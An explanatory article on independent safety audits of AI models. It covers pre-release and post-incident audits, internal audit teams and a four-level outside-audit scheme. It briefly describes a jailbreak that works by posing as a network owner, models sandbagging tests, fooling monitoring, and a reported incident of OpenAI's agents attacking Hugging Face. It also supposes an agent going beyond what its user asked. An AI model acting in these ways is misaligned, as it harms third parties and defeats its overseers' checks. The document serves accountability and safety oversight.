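# Independent safety audits of AI models before deployment and after incidents

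## What an AI audit is, and when it takes place

An AI safety audit is a structured check of an AI system, or of the company that builds it, against a stated claim or standard, and ends in a reported conclusion. Auditors may work before a model's release, so that problems can be fixed first, or after release, to monitor a system in use or investigate an incident. Some companies audit their own models, some hire outsiders, and some submit to audits because a law requires it. Much of the recent debate concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time.

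AI auditing comes from older fields. *Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023) dates the modern financial audit to 1844, when the British Parliament required company directors to give investors audited accounts. Shareholders no longer ran the businesses they owned, so they needed someone other than the managers to check the figures. AI raises a similar problem, because the developer (the company that trains a model) knows far more about the model than its users do and has commercial reasons to launch quickly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that more openness would not solve this by itself, because many relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret.

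### The parts of an audit

Definitions of an AI audit vary. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines it as an independent assessment of a named target against stated expectations, for the purpose of accountability. Brundage and colleagues describe it as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. Together, these definitions give an audit five parts: a target, a claim or standard, evidence, an auditor and a reported conclusion.

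In a hypothetical case, a developer plans to release a model named Larch as a coding assistant. The developer states that Larch, with its safeguards on, gives no working help to anyone breaking into another party's computer network. Safeguards are measures, such as refusals and filters, that stop people from using a model's dangerous abilities. The object of the audit is the version of Larch that the developer plans to release, the claim is the developer's statement, and the auditor is an outside firm.

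The firm first gathers evidence through an evaluation, a test of what a model can do or tends to do. It sets Larch 200 break-in exercises on dummy networks, and Larch completes 62 with the filters off and 3 with them on. The firm then uses red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail or cause harm to find its weaknesses before others do. Six testers spend two weeks trying to get past Larch's refusals, and discover that it will help anyone who poses as the network's owner.

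Before reporting a conclusion from these results, the auditor still has to decide whether three completed exercises amount to "working help", whether customers will get the same copy that was tested, and whether the company's fix for the network-owner trick still works when testers vary the wording. Here, the auditor would probably conclude that the claim as stated is false, though the company might be able to defend a narrower one.

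People use these words loosely, especially "red-teaming". According to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), red-teaming lacks a coherent theoretical foundation, although its practitioners generally aim to identify all the ways a system could do harm. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) notes that automated attack tools have made red-teaming harder to distinguish from benchmark tests. It also cites the developer Anthropic, which treats red-teaming as a qualitative step that can precede quantitative evaluation. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends pairing red-teaming with ordinary testing. That seems right, because one successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but even two weeks of failed attacks prove little, since nobody knows what share of the possible attacks the testers tried.

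The choice of standard can matter as much as the tests. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) revisit the dispute over COMPAS, software used in US criminal justice to score the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported that the software produced false positives more often for Black defendants, marking them as high-risk when they did not go on to reoffend. The software's developer replied that its scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponded to the same risk in every group.

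Both statements can be true. Suppose that a "high-risk" label means a 60 per cent chance of reoffending in each of two groups, and a "low-risk" label means a 20 per cent chance. The software labels 500 of 1,000 people high-risk in the first group and 200 of 1,000 in the second. In the first group, 600 people never reoffend, and 200 of them (33 per cent) are labelled high-risk. In the second group, 720 people never reoffend, and 80 of them (11 per cent) are labelled high-risk. Two competent auditors with the same data could therefore reach opposite verdicts, depending on which standard they chose. Safety is in a weaker position than fairness because it has fewer agreed standards. Vadlamani and colleagues observe that much safety work still assumes people will know unsafe behaviour when they see it.

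### Before release and after it

An ex-ante audit takes place before a developer releases or deploys a model, and an ex-post audit takes place afterwards. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires an ex-ante check, called a conformity assessment, for some systems. Birhane and colleagues add a middle stage, *in media res*, for audits during a cycle of redesign and restricted re-release.

Mökander credits the distinction between ex-ante and ex-post audits to the sociologist Amitai Etzioni and the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who wrote several articles on the oversight of AI in 2016. They wanted checks after release because AI systems learn. Etzioni and Etzioni (2016) argued in *Keeping AI Legal* that certifying a self-driving car once is not enough, because its software keeps changing as the car gathers data. The car might, for instance, learn from other drivers to break the speed limit.

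Chat models do not quite fit that picture, since their weights (the numbers a model acquires in training) mostly stay fixed between releases. The conclusion still applies to them, however. As Brundage and colleagues point out, a developer can change how an unaltered model behaves by rewriting its standing instructions, relaxing a filter or connecting a new tool. An accurate audit finding may therefore become misleading within a week.

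The term "ex post" covers two jobs. Mökander's survey mentions only continuing monitoring, in which auditors follow a system's performance over time as it meets new data, with no particular harm in view. The other job is investigation, which starts from a harmful incident, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, and works back to the cause. *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values*, the Etzionis' companion article, has an example of each, although the overseers in it are themselves AI programs. A "monitor" in a self-driving car makes sure that what the car learns does not lead it to break the law. An "interrogator" investigates a series of drone crashes to establish whether the cause was sabotage, a design flaw or the drone's software.

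Timing changes the auditors' task considerably in the invented example. Before release, Larch's auditors have to predict how the model might fail. They do not know who will use it or what tools customers will connect to it, so they test for the failures that seem most likely or most serious. They also have to consider that the developer may have tuned the model to familiar tests. Vadlamani and colleagues cite Volkswagen's diesel scandal as an example of a company doing this. But auditing before release has the great advantage that problems can be fixed before they harm anyone outside the company. If the auditors find the network-owner trick in May, the company can postpone the launch or retrain the model.

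Suppose instead that the company releases Larch in June, and in September someone uses it to break into a hospital's billing system. The investigators no longer have to guess which failure matters. They have to find its cause, and several causes would fit the facts:

- The intruder found a new phrasing that gets past the refusals.
- An engineer relaxed a filter in August for one large customer.
- The intruder stole an account with special permissions.
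- Larch, working through a long task by itself, went beyond what its user had asked.

Each explanation calls for a different remedy and assigns blame differently. To choose among them, investigators need the conversation, the filter settings on that day and the account's history. If the company deletes conversations after thirty days and keeps no record of filter changes, investigators may have to report that two or three explanations remain possible.

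Etzioni and Etzioni illustrated the same predicament with an imaginary bank. A court has established that the bank's lending program discriminated against African American applicants, but must still determine whether the bank told its programmers to use race or the program learned from the data that race could stand in for other factors. No expert witness can settle the matter, because the program kept no record of its steps. The example is ten years old, but poor record-keeping is still common. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, write that developers often work on several projects at once and regard documentation as slow and optional, and that many companies lack effective logs. An investigation thus depends heavily on what somebody chose to record months before the incident, so ex-ante auditors have good reason to inspect the logging as well as the model.

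Models are also harder to repair by this stage. Vadlamani and colleagues note that a company correcting a deployed model does not have time to retrain it fully, and harm may continue until the model is fixed.

### Who audits, and what they can see

In an internal audit, company staff check the developer's work and report to the board. They must not check their own work. In a third-party audit, the checking is done by an organisation that the developer neither owns nor controls, although the developer often commissions and pays for the audit. In a government audit, a public body does the checking, sometimes with legal powers to demand evidence and sometimes by agreement with the company.

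Birhane and colleagues instead count any auditor with a contract with the company as internal, including a consulting firm that the company has hired. The wording is confusing, but the concern behind it is fair, because a firm that depends on a client for its fee has reasons to be gentle with it. Auditors without a contract are freer to criticise, but they struggle to obtain information and are exposed to retaliation from the companies they study.

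How much auditors can see often depends on who they are. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. White-box access adds the weights and the activations, which are the intermediate values a model computes while producing an answer. Many arrangements fall in between ("grey-box") and may include samples of internal logs or the model's written-out reasoning. A black-box auditor could observe that Larch refuses to write an attack, while an auditor with deeper access could retrain a copy to remove the refusals and then measure how well it can hack.

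According to Vadlamani and colleagues, internal teams typically have white-box access, trusted third parties have grey-box access, regulators have one or the other, and outside researchers have only black-box access. Although internal teams have the most access, Verma and colleagues report that the public does not regard internal audits as credible or independent, partly because companies rarely share the results.

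Auditors must also decide whether to examine a model or an organisation. *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* (Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar, 2024) proposes governance audits of the developer, model audits before release, and continuing audits of the applications that other firms build on the model. Brundage and colleagues put the organisation first, arguing that a correct finding about one model can mislead people about the company. The public version of Larch might pass every test while the company's engineers use an unfiltered version with access to internal servers. Or the weights might be stored on a poorly secured machine, and a thief could copy them and run Larch without safeguards.

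That argument is persuasive as far as risk goes, but audits of organisations are harder to arrange, because researchers can read a company's internal records or interview its staff only if the company cooperates or a law compels it to. They can test a public model's outputs without anyone's permission, as Mökander points out.

### Assurance and guarantee

A good audit provides assurance, meaning justified confidence in a stated claim. No audit can guarantee that a particular failure is impossible, partly for arithmetic reasons.

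Suppose the company repairs Larch, and testers then make 300 attempts to get forbidden help from it, all of which fail. If each attempt had a probability *p* of succeeding, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be (1 − *p*)^300, which stays above 5 per cent for any *p* below about 1 per cent. The safeguards could therefore still fail nearly once in every hundred attempts. If Larch received 100,000 such requests a month, it could give forbidden help almost 1,000 times. The calculation assumes that the testers' attempts resemble those of real attackers, who may have more time and better ideas.

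Auditors in other industries offer either "limited" or "reasonable" assurance, with "reasonable" implying more confidence in the conclusion. The public often believes that an audit guarantees more than it does, such as the absence of fraud. Brundage and colleagues call the difference between this belief and the narrower job auditors actually do the "expectations gap". They accept that even the strictest verification they can envisage would not give an absolute guarantee. Mökander makes a similar point about food safety, where audits can reduce the risk of incidents but never eliminate it. He also warns that safety audits can turn into box-ticking, which creates a false sense of security and may leave people worse off than if there had been no audit.

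A careful conclusion about Larch would therefore specify the version, the filter settings, the dates, the testers' access and the number of attempts, and it would no longer apply once the company changed the model or its settings.

The bare statement that someone has audited a model conveys very little of this. Five questions help to establish what any particular audit is worth:

- Who audits, and who chooses and pays them?
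- What may they see of the model, the records and the staff?
- When do they do the work: before release, during use or after an incident?
- What may they publish? Birhane and colleagues describe a law firm that markets much of its AI work as "privileged and confidential", so that outsiders can hardly tell what it has changed.
- What follows from a bad finding? Birhane and colleagues reviewed 341 academic papers, along with work by journalists, law firms, consultancies, campaigners and governments, and found that only some audits led to the accountability their authors wanted. Work by Foxglove, a non-profit law firm, contributed to the reversal of an algorithm that graded British school-leavers. The effect of many academic audits was unclear.

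## An internal audit team at an AI company

Internal audit is standard at listed companies, banks and public bodies. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how a frontier developer could set up an internal audit team to check its handling of catastrophic risks. The paper does not report a trial of this design. At the time, developers were already hiring outside firms to test particular model abilities, but Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone checked whether a company as a whole followed its own safety rules.

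The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers one reason to fill that gap. It requires signatories to make someone responsible for assessing how well they manage systemic risk, and to report the results to the board or its equivalent. Each company can choose who does the assessment.

### Builders, risk teams and auditors

Many companies divide the control of risk among three groups of staff. The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's global body, promotes this arrangement as the "three lines" model:

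- Operating teams (the first line) build and run the product, and are responsible for the risks it creates.
- Risk teams (the second line), such as compliance, set limits, advise the operating teams and challenge their decisions.
- Internal audit (the third line) checks the work of both and reports to the board.

Unlike the first two groups, which answer to management, internal auditors answer to the board, so a chief executive cannot simply tell them to drop an awkward subject.

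A developer's own model testers are not part of internal audit, though people sometimes call their work auditing. Testers who run evaluations to help engineers improve a model are part of an operating team. Testers in a separate safety group, with the power to set thresholds and object to a launch, are closer to a risk team. Internal auditors should check the work of both. The sample audit plan in Gomez and colleagues' paper allots 100 days to checking whether a company's tests for dangerous hacking abilities are reliable.

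For Larch, the invented coding assistant, the testers would test whether the model can break into a network. The auditors would check whether the testers tried hard enough and whether managers acted on the results. They could also compare the digital fingerprints of the tested model and the release version to confirm that customers will get the version that passed.

### What the team checks, and how often

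The head of the team, usually called the Chief Audit Executive, ranks the company's risks by likelihood and impact and traces how each could lead to harm. The controls along that path become candidates for an audit. For the risk that someone uses a model to mount a catastrophic cyberattack, these controls include the capability tests, the filters, the monitoring of users, the incident response team and the decision to release. The board then approves an audit plan, typically for the next twelve months.

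Gomez and colleagues sort the possible audits into three levels. Model-level audits examine the model's behaviour, such as whether its filters still work when people try to get round them. They address the danger at its source, but they need scarce specialists, can delay a release and go out of date quickly as attackers find new tricks. They also don't help if someone steals the weights.

System-level audits cover the infrastructure around the model, including access controls, logs, monitoring and incident response. Ordinary IT auditors already have many of the necessary skills, and the findings stay valid longer because infrastructure changes more slowly than attacks do. These audits can show whether the company would notice a successful attack on the filters, but not how often attacks succeed.

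Governance-level audits examine who may approve a launch, how staff can escalate an objection and whether the company keeps its published commitments. They are the cheapest type of audit and rely mostly on interviews and documents. Their weakness is that a company can have good paperwork and bad practices. The credit-reporting company Equifax had risk registers and incident policies in 2017, but intruders exploited known vulnerabilities it had left unpatched.

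Gomez and colleagues think audits are most valuable when they combine the levels. A new team with a small budget would probably do best to start by auditing systems, because outside firms already test models, and documents alone are weak evidence.

In most industries, auditors review high-risk areas every year and low-risk areas every two or three years. That is slow for frontier AI. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so three could appear between annual audits. They would keep the annual cycle for governance and stable systems, and audit the riskiest areas every three or six months after a serious incident or an unexpected jump in a model's abilities. Automated checks could monitor the logs continuously, but the checks would need auditing too.

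The team could carry out an unscheduled review in six to eight weeks when something unexpected happens. Developers already examine some incidents themselves, as OpenAI did after its agents attacked Hugging Face, but the audit team's members would not have built the systems involved.

More auditing is not always better, because every audit takes time from engineers and safety staff, who must find documents, sit for interviews and fix what the auditors discover.

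### Access and outside help

Professional standards say that internal auditors should have unrestricted access to whatever they need. Gomez and colleagues divide this material into four kinds:

- structural, such as organisation charts and board minutes;
- procedural, such as system documentation and written procedures;
- operational, such as interviews and incident records;
- technical, such as weights, logs and code.

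Auditors with only the first two kinds of access can judge whether a control looks sound on paper, but not whether it works. Yet each extra person who can reach the weights adds to the risk of a leak. Gomez and colleagues suggest that general auditors read governance documents on ordinary company systems, while technical specialists work in a "clean room", a computing environment that blocks copying and outside connections and records everything they do. If a company still refuses technical access, the auditors should state that they can offer only limited assurance.

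The company must also decide whether to employ the auditors itself. Its own staff know how things really work and can keep secrets inside the building, but outsiders may think that the company is marking its own homework. A hired firm can start quickly and looks more independent. However, it needs to take in sensitive information, and it may be selling the same client other services. The British online bank Monzo began with a fully outsourced team in 2018, moved to a mixture and had brought most of the work in-house by 2024. (In an outsourced team, the word "internal" describes the reporting line more than the workforce.)

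Gomez and colleagues favour a mixture, in which an employee runs the team and calls in specialists for particular jobs. They point to a review of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage risk report carried out by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's answers to a detailed set of assumptions and did not inspect most of the sensitive evidence directly. This protects secrets, but an outside reviewer who depends on the company's answers adds less independence than readers might expect.

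### The 2020 design

The idea of auditing AI from the inside is older than today's frontier models. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, proposed a procedure for internal audits before launch. Most of the team worked at Google. They were responding to a problem with outside audits, which tended to expose bias only after a product had already harmed people. Their standard was the company's own published AI principles, such as fairness and privacy, and their procedure has five stages:

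| Stage | What happens | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Auditors review the product's purpose and who might suffer from it | Ethical review; social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Auditors identify who built what, interview them and start a list of possible failures | Stakeholder map; field study |
| Artifact collection | Auditors gather the development records | Checklist; "model cards" and "datasheets" describing the model and its data |
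| Testing | Auditors try to make the system fail | Test results; chart ranking risks by likelihood and severity |
| Reflection | Auditors compare the results with the principles, and plan repairs with the engineers | Final risk analysis; repair plan; design history file; summary report |

Raji and colleagues illustrated the method with an imaginary consultancy and two clients. One client wants photo booths that take a picture when the customer smiles. The auditors find that the smile detector works worse for some groups, so the engineers can retrain it on more varied faces and go ahead. The other client wants software to screen for child abuse. A false alarm might break up a family and a missed case might lead to a child's death, so the audit could end the project. Raji and colleagues expected such audits to be "boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", and thought that slowing development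 was part of the audits' purpose.

Much of this still applies, especially the emphasis on records. But the 2020 procedure starts from a product's intended use, and a frontier model has thousands of uses, many of which its developer has not thought of. Auditors now also have to consider attackers who adapt to each new filter, theft of the weights, and the company's own use of a model before release. Raji and colleagues treated an internal auditor's wide access only as an advantage, but at a frontier developer it is also a security risk.

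Gomez and colleagues are also stricter about independence. The 2020 design sends findings to company leaders and product teams, while the later one sends them to the board. The 2020 design also lets auditors write missing documents themselves, which comes close to checking their own work.

### From a sample to the board

Suppose managers tell the board six weeks before Larch's launch that the company logs every internal use of the model. Engineers already work with an unfiltered copy, so any investigation of its misuse would depend on that log.

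The internal auditor decides to test the claim on a sample of sessions. She draws it from the computing cluster's record of every job that loads Larch's weights, because a sample drawn from the log would miss any unlogged sessions. The cluster's record shows 40,000 sessions in the past month. She picks 300 at random and searches the log for each.

She finds 288. The other 12 all ran on one server, where a research team loads the weights directly, bypassing the software that writes the log. One missing session would have disproved the claim that every session is logged, but the sample also lets her estimate how many are missing. The estimate is about 4 per cent, or 1,600 a month, with a plausible range of roughly 900 to 2,700. The real figure could be higher still, because a copy of Larch on a machine outside the cluster would appear in neither record, so she also asks engineers where else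 they run the model.

Her report gives the finding, a risk rating, the likely impact, a recommendation, the managers' response and the name of the person who must fix the problem. Gomez and colleagues give a similar example, in which a company's routine deletion schedule destroyed conversation records before investigators could use them. The auditors recommend keeping records of suspicious sessions for longer, perhaps 90 days.

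The head of research objects to the "high" rating because the server holds no customer data. The auditor includes his objection in the report but keeps the rating, and the Chief Audit Executive takes the report to the board three weeks before launch. The board could postpone the launch or accept the risk and record that decision in the minutes, but it chooses to close the server until its activity is logged. After the repair, the auditor draws a new sample so that the board doesn't have to rely on the managers' word that the log is complete.

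### The auditor's employer

An outside auditor with black-box access could not have discovered any of this. Raji and colleagues point out that companies often protect training data and unfinished models as trade secrets. An employee can examine the servers, read the records and question the engineers while a problem is still easy to fix.

The drawback of internal auditors is that the company pays them. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they examine, and warn that audits can become a way to manage its reputation. Gomez and colleagues recommend keeping auditors separate from product and safety teams, shielding them from incentives tied to a launch, and making engineers wait before they audit controls they helped to design. Those incentives may be hard to remove if staff own shares in the company. Reporting to the board protects auditors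 from their managers, but the board usually wants the product to succeed too.

David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI gives some evidence of the pressures on safety staff. According to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), he spent three and a half years at the company, helped draft its preparedness framework (its rules for handling dangerous capabilities) and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier launches. Explaining his decision in *The Atlantic* in October 2026, he wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without taking enough care, and called for safeguards more like those in nuclear power and aviation. He did not blame his former colleagues, whom he described as smart and hard-working, according to Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026).

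OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage and secure, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. It also said it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. Constantin notes that OpenAI did hold a model back that same week, shelving the launch of Astra after it failed the company's own safety tests.

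Robinson's account is only one person's, and the press reports describe a complaint about pace and culture, not about altered findings. His work was closer to that of a risk team, and he was not an internal auditor, so his departure does not show that Gomez and colleagues' design would fail. Still, it suggests that competent, well-meaning employees may be unable to slow a company down.

A direct line to the board would help an auditor with a specific fault, such as Larch's unlogged server. It would help much less if the problem were the company's pace, which the board itself has approved. An auditor who could not persuade the board would have little choice but to give in or resign. Unless the company also submitted to an outside audit (the next proposal describes four grades of these), the public might never learn what she had found.

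## A proposal for four levels of outside audit

In January 2026, Miles Brundage launched a non-profit institute to promote outside audits of frontier developers. He had spent seven years at OpenAI as a policy researcher and adviser before leaving in October 2024. He said in an interview that companies "kind of write their own rules" about working with outside experts (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*).

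The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is a think tank that plans some pilot audits with companies but does not intend to become an audit firm. At its launch it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted, enough to pay 14 staff for two years. The donors include charities, an AI insurance company and some employees of frontier developers. Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that no donor provides most of the money, but that Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered free credit for using their models.

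The institute's plan is set out in a paper by Brundage and colleagues, published at the launch. Several co-authors work for organisations that test models, such as METR and Apollo Research, which could gain business if developers adopted the plan. These co-authors are also among the few people who know from experience what developers will show an outsider.

### What the audit would cover

Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both require "deep, secure access" to information that is not public, so tests that anyone could run on a released product do not qualify. The proposal is mainly for developers that do not publish their model weights. Auditors face different problems with published weights, which anyone can copy.

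The audits would address four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, theft or tampering, and harms from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence. Brundage and colleagues compared this list with 300 recent entries in the AI Incident Database, and the only cases it missed either involved no frontier system or did not cause very significant harm. The authors leave out wider effects, such as economic upheaval and the gradual loss of human skills, because they want audits to focus on harms traceable to a company's decisions.

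The proposal calls for audits of the whole company, mainly to avoid "abstraction errors", such as judging the company by the public version of Larch when its engineers use an unfiltered one. A developer also keeps many other models, including research versions, previews for partners and copies in customers' own data centres, so an auditor may examine only the best-behaved of them.

A system can also be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe. A model might refuse to plan a burglary but answer ten innocent-looking questions, from ten accounts, that add up to the same plan. Conversely, strong controls can make a model with worrying abilities fairly safe to use.

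Auditors would therefore examine the company's models and software, its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. Hardware records may reveal a large training run or an internal deployment that nobody mentioned. Interviews about decision-making help auditors judge the documents they receive. For example, a release checklist is weak evidence if staff admit they fill it in after launch.

Private firms and non-profits would do most of this work, while governments would set minimum standards and punish negligent auditors. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments could hire enough specialists or adapt quickly enough to do it all themselves, and they don't want a single institution to hold all the power over AI. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) describes rival proposals for a single independent testing body and for government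 approval before release.

### The four levels

The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) indicate how much confidence people can have in an audit's conclusions, not how safe the company is. An auditor could report with high assurance that a company's security is terrible. Auditors look mostly for mistakes at the lower two levels and also look for deliberate deception at the upper two. Brundage and colleagues describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

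| | AAL-1: limited | AAL-2: moderate | AAL-3: high | AAL-4: very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Duration** | A few weeks to a few months | Several months or more | Several years | Continuous |
| **Rough cost** | $300,000 to $600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| **Access** | Black-box access to several versions, with filters on and off; the model's written-out reasoning; a few internal documents | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of logs; incident records; staff in several departments | White-box access to all models; full training and computing records; any relevant person or process | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware and short-notice visits to buildings |
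| **Methods** | Private tests; limited red-teaming; interviews with key staff | Repeating some of the company's tests; longer red-teaming; comparing decisions with written rules | Automated monitoring; reviewing major decisions as they happen | Several independent teams; surprise inspections; rewards for whistleblowers; attempts to fool the monitoring |
| **What auditors take on trust** | Most of what the company tells them | That their samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving them | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | That long-studied cryptography is sound |
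| **What they can find** | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in the paperwork | Carelessness; cherry-picked results; rules that staff ignore | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |
| **What they can miss** | Abilities that take skill to bring out; undisclosed systems; practice that differs from the paperwork | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | Corrupted monitoring or hardware; collusion between several parties | Methods of evasion that nobody foresaw |

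The paper's sample conclusions illustrate the differences between the levels. After three weeks, an AAL-1 auditor might report finding no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor might report that the company's own test results were reproducible and that it followed its release rules for that launch. An AAL-3 auditor might confirm from computing records that the company carried out no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size.

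AAL-2 auditors also check that customers receive the model that was audited, and they look for "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Black-box testers can easily mistake sandbagging for a lack of ability. Later experiments (covered below) examine how much deeper access helps.

### One claim at each level

Suppose Larch's developer claims that "the model's weights are protected against theft by a skilled criminal group". The auditors first need to define "skilled criminal group", which could mean three people with stolen passwords or forty people with a bribed engineer. They and the company agree that it means ten experienced hackers with a year, $1 million and no inside help. The case is invented, but the descriptions of the levels suggest what evidence each audit would produce.

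At AAL-1, the auditors have five weeks. They spend most of that time testing Larch's behaviour, from which they learn almost nothing about where the weights are. They also read the security policy and interview the head of security, who says that the company stores the weights in 14 places and that only 12 employees can copy them. The auditors would notice if the policy omitted encryption or contradicted her figures. Otherwise they can report only that the company describes sensible protections and that they saw no obvious gap.

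At AAL-2, security specialists spend six months on the claim and examine four of the 14 places closely. The access records show that 31 accounts can copy the weights, and several belong to people who have left the company. The auditors also read reports of past break-ins and hire penetration testers, who try to steal a dummy file from the same machines. If the company closes the extra accounts and the testers fail to steal the file, the auditors can say that the protections in those four places work as described.

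The auditors still have to assume that the other ten places are similar to the four they check. If the company had protected one of the 14 badly, auditors who chose four at random would miss it 71 per cent of the time (10 divided by 14). They would do better by choosing the places that looked riskiest, as long as the company had described them accurately.

At AAL-3, the auditors examine all 14 places and monitor them for several years. Automated checks alert them if someone makes a new copy or if an unusual amount of data leaves the building. The penetration testers return whenever the company makes a major change. The auditors can then report that the protections held throughout the period against testers with the agreed skills and budget. Real thieves might still get in through an undiscovered software flaw or by tampering with the monitoring itself.

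At AAL-4, the auditors no longer assume that the company is honest, because managers may be hiding a copy of the weights or a past theft. Separate teams inspect buildings without warning, check chips for signs of tampering and offer rewards to employees who report hidden copies. These measures would make the auditors much harder to deceive. They would matter far more to a rival government than to a customer, whose confidence that the weights are safe from criminals would rise relatively little unless the customer already suspected the company of lying.

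### Where developers should start

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The most advanced developers might be defined as companies that, within the past year, have produced a system less than three months behind the best available.

The reasons are largely practical. Outsiders have already done AAL-1 work, and the paper counts METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first examples. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to become possible by the middle of the year if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and better ways to protect secrets. (A later section covers the 2026 pilot in which outside evaluators worked inside OpenAI.) They judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible.

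Cost and risk are also reasons to have two tiers. People understand the newest and most capable models least, and an error about them could do the most damage, so it makes sense to spend more on checking them. But a small company might give up on a product if even an AAL-1 audit cost too much.

AAL-2 is probably the more valuable of the two recommendations, because it is the first level at which auditors rely mainly on direct evidence. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other fields would not count AAL-1 work as an audit. A developer could truthfully advertise that it had "passed an independent audit" after a few weeks of tests and interviews, which would widen the expectations gap described earlier. To address this, Brundage and colleagues propose that every report state its level. That should help insurers and corporate buyers, but most people will not know what "AAL-1" means.

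### What a treaty would need

AAL-4 is meant to be "treaty-grade". If the United States and China agreed on basic safety standards for AI, for example, each would want proof that the other was complying and would have to assume that the other might cheat.

The auditors' hardest task would be to show that they had seen everything, because a spy or an employee could carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. Auditors can partly address this through compute accounting, in which they add up a developer's total computing power and subtract the amount used for work the developer can explain.

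Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips. In a 30-day month they provide 72 million chip-hours, and the logs account for 70.5 million. If the treaty restricts training runs of more than 5 million chip-hours, a restricted run could not fit in the missing 1.5 million that month. But a developer could spread the run over four months, hiding 1.5 million chip-hours in each, so the auditors would have to track the total across months. This check would also be useless if the developer had a second, undeclared data centre, which is one reason the plan includes surprise inspections and rewards for whistleblowers.

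Secrecy is another obstacle, because the records that would prove compliance also contain information that companies and governments want to protect. Arms-control negotiators have long faced the same trade-off. One possible tool is a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way to prove a statement about private data without revealing the data. Another is a data diode, a one-way connection that could send agreed measurements out of a data centre without letting commands in. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have taken part in tests that kept both sides' information private, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

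Both governments would also have to trust the equipment. Independent teams would need to try to fool it, and the states would probably have to provide security clearances and accept inspectors from more than one country. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-4 might be ready in late 2027 if major investment began soon, but the political conditions for it may not be in place by then. The researchers knew of no Chinese model that outsiders had tested before its release, and they did not try to solve the political and cultural problems of auditing in China.

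### The developers' own view

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of frontier developers, had already published its own account of outside assessment in August 2025. It lists three functions, which Larch can illustrate:

- **Confirmation** checks the developer's own work. An outsider might rerun the 200 break-in exercises, ask whether the dummy networks resemble real ones, or examine the argument that three successes are few enough for a release.
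- **Robustness** assessment uses the outsider's own methods, including attempts to get past the safeguards. The red-teamers who discovered the network-owner trick were doing this.
- **Supplementation** provides extra staff or knowledge. If the developer employed nobody who understood hospital networks, it could hire a specialist to design a test.

The proposal describes limits to what outside auditors can confirm. To repeat a test, they need a nearly identical model and a full record of the original procedure, which developers often find hard to supply. Even then, the results may differ because a model's answers vary from one run to the next. Reviewing a test's design will not reveal errors in how engineers ran it. Reviewing the safety argument as a whole relies on documents that describe how safeguards are supposed to work.

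The Frontier Model Forum, which represents developers, and AVERI agree that models closer to dangerous abilities need more scrutiny, but they differ over how much control the developer should keep. In the Forum's version, outside assessment supplements internal work "where appropriate", and the company decides when to use it and how deep it should go. The Forum's account explicitly leaves out broader auditing and checks on legal compliance. A developer could follow it and never let an outsider examine how it stores model weights or decides on releases.

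Supplementation is useful, but it is closer to consulting than to auditing, and Brundage and colleagues would require audit firms to keep the two strictly separate.

### Who would pay

An audit is of little use if the auditor is afraid to report bad news. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims still rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or outside assessors the companies choose.

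Almost everyone in the field rejects fees that depend on the result. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, rules them out. But even with a fixed fee, an auditor may want next year's contract or early access to the next model. Brundage and colleagues cite the Enron and Wirecard accounting scandals as warnings of what can happen when auditors get most of their income from a few large clients.

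In other professions, concern often begins when one client provides 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's fees. With so few frontier developers, a specialist AI auditor would find it hard to stay below that share. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the threshold may have to be higher for AI. They would also forbid lead auditors to own shares in the company they audit, make people wait before moving between developers and audit firms, and publish auditors' financial ties.

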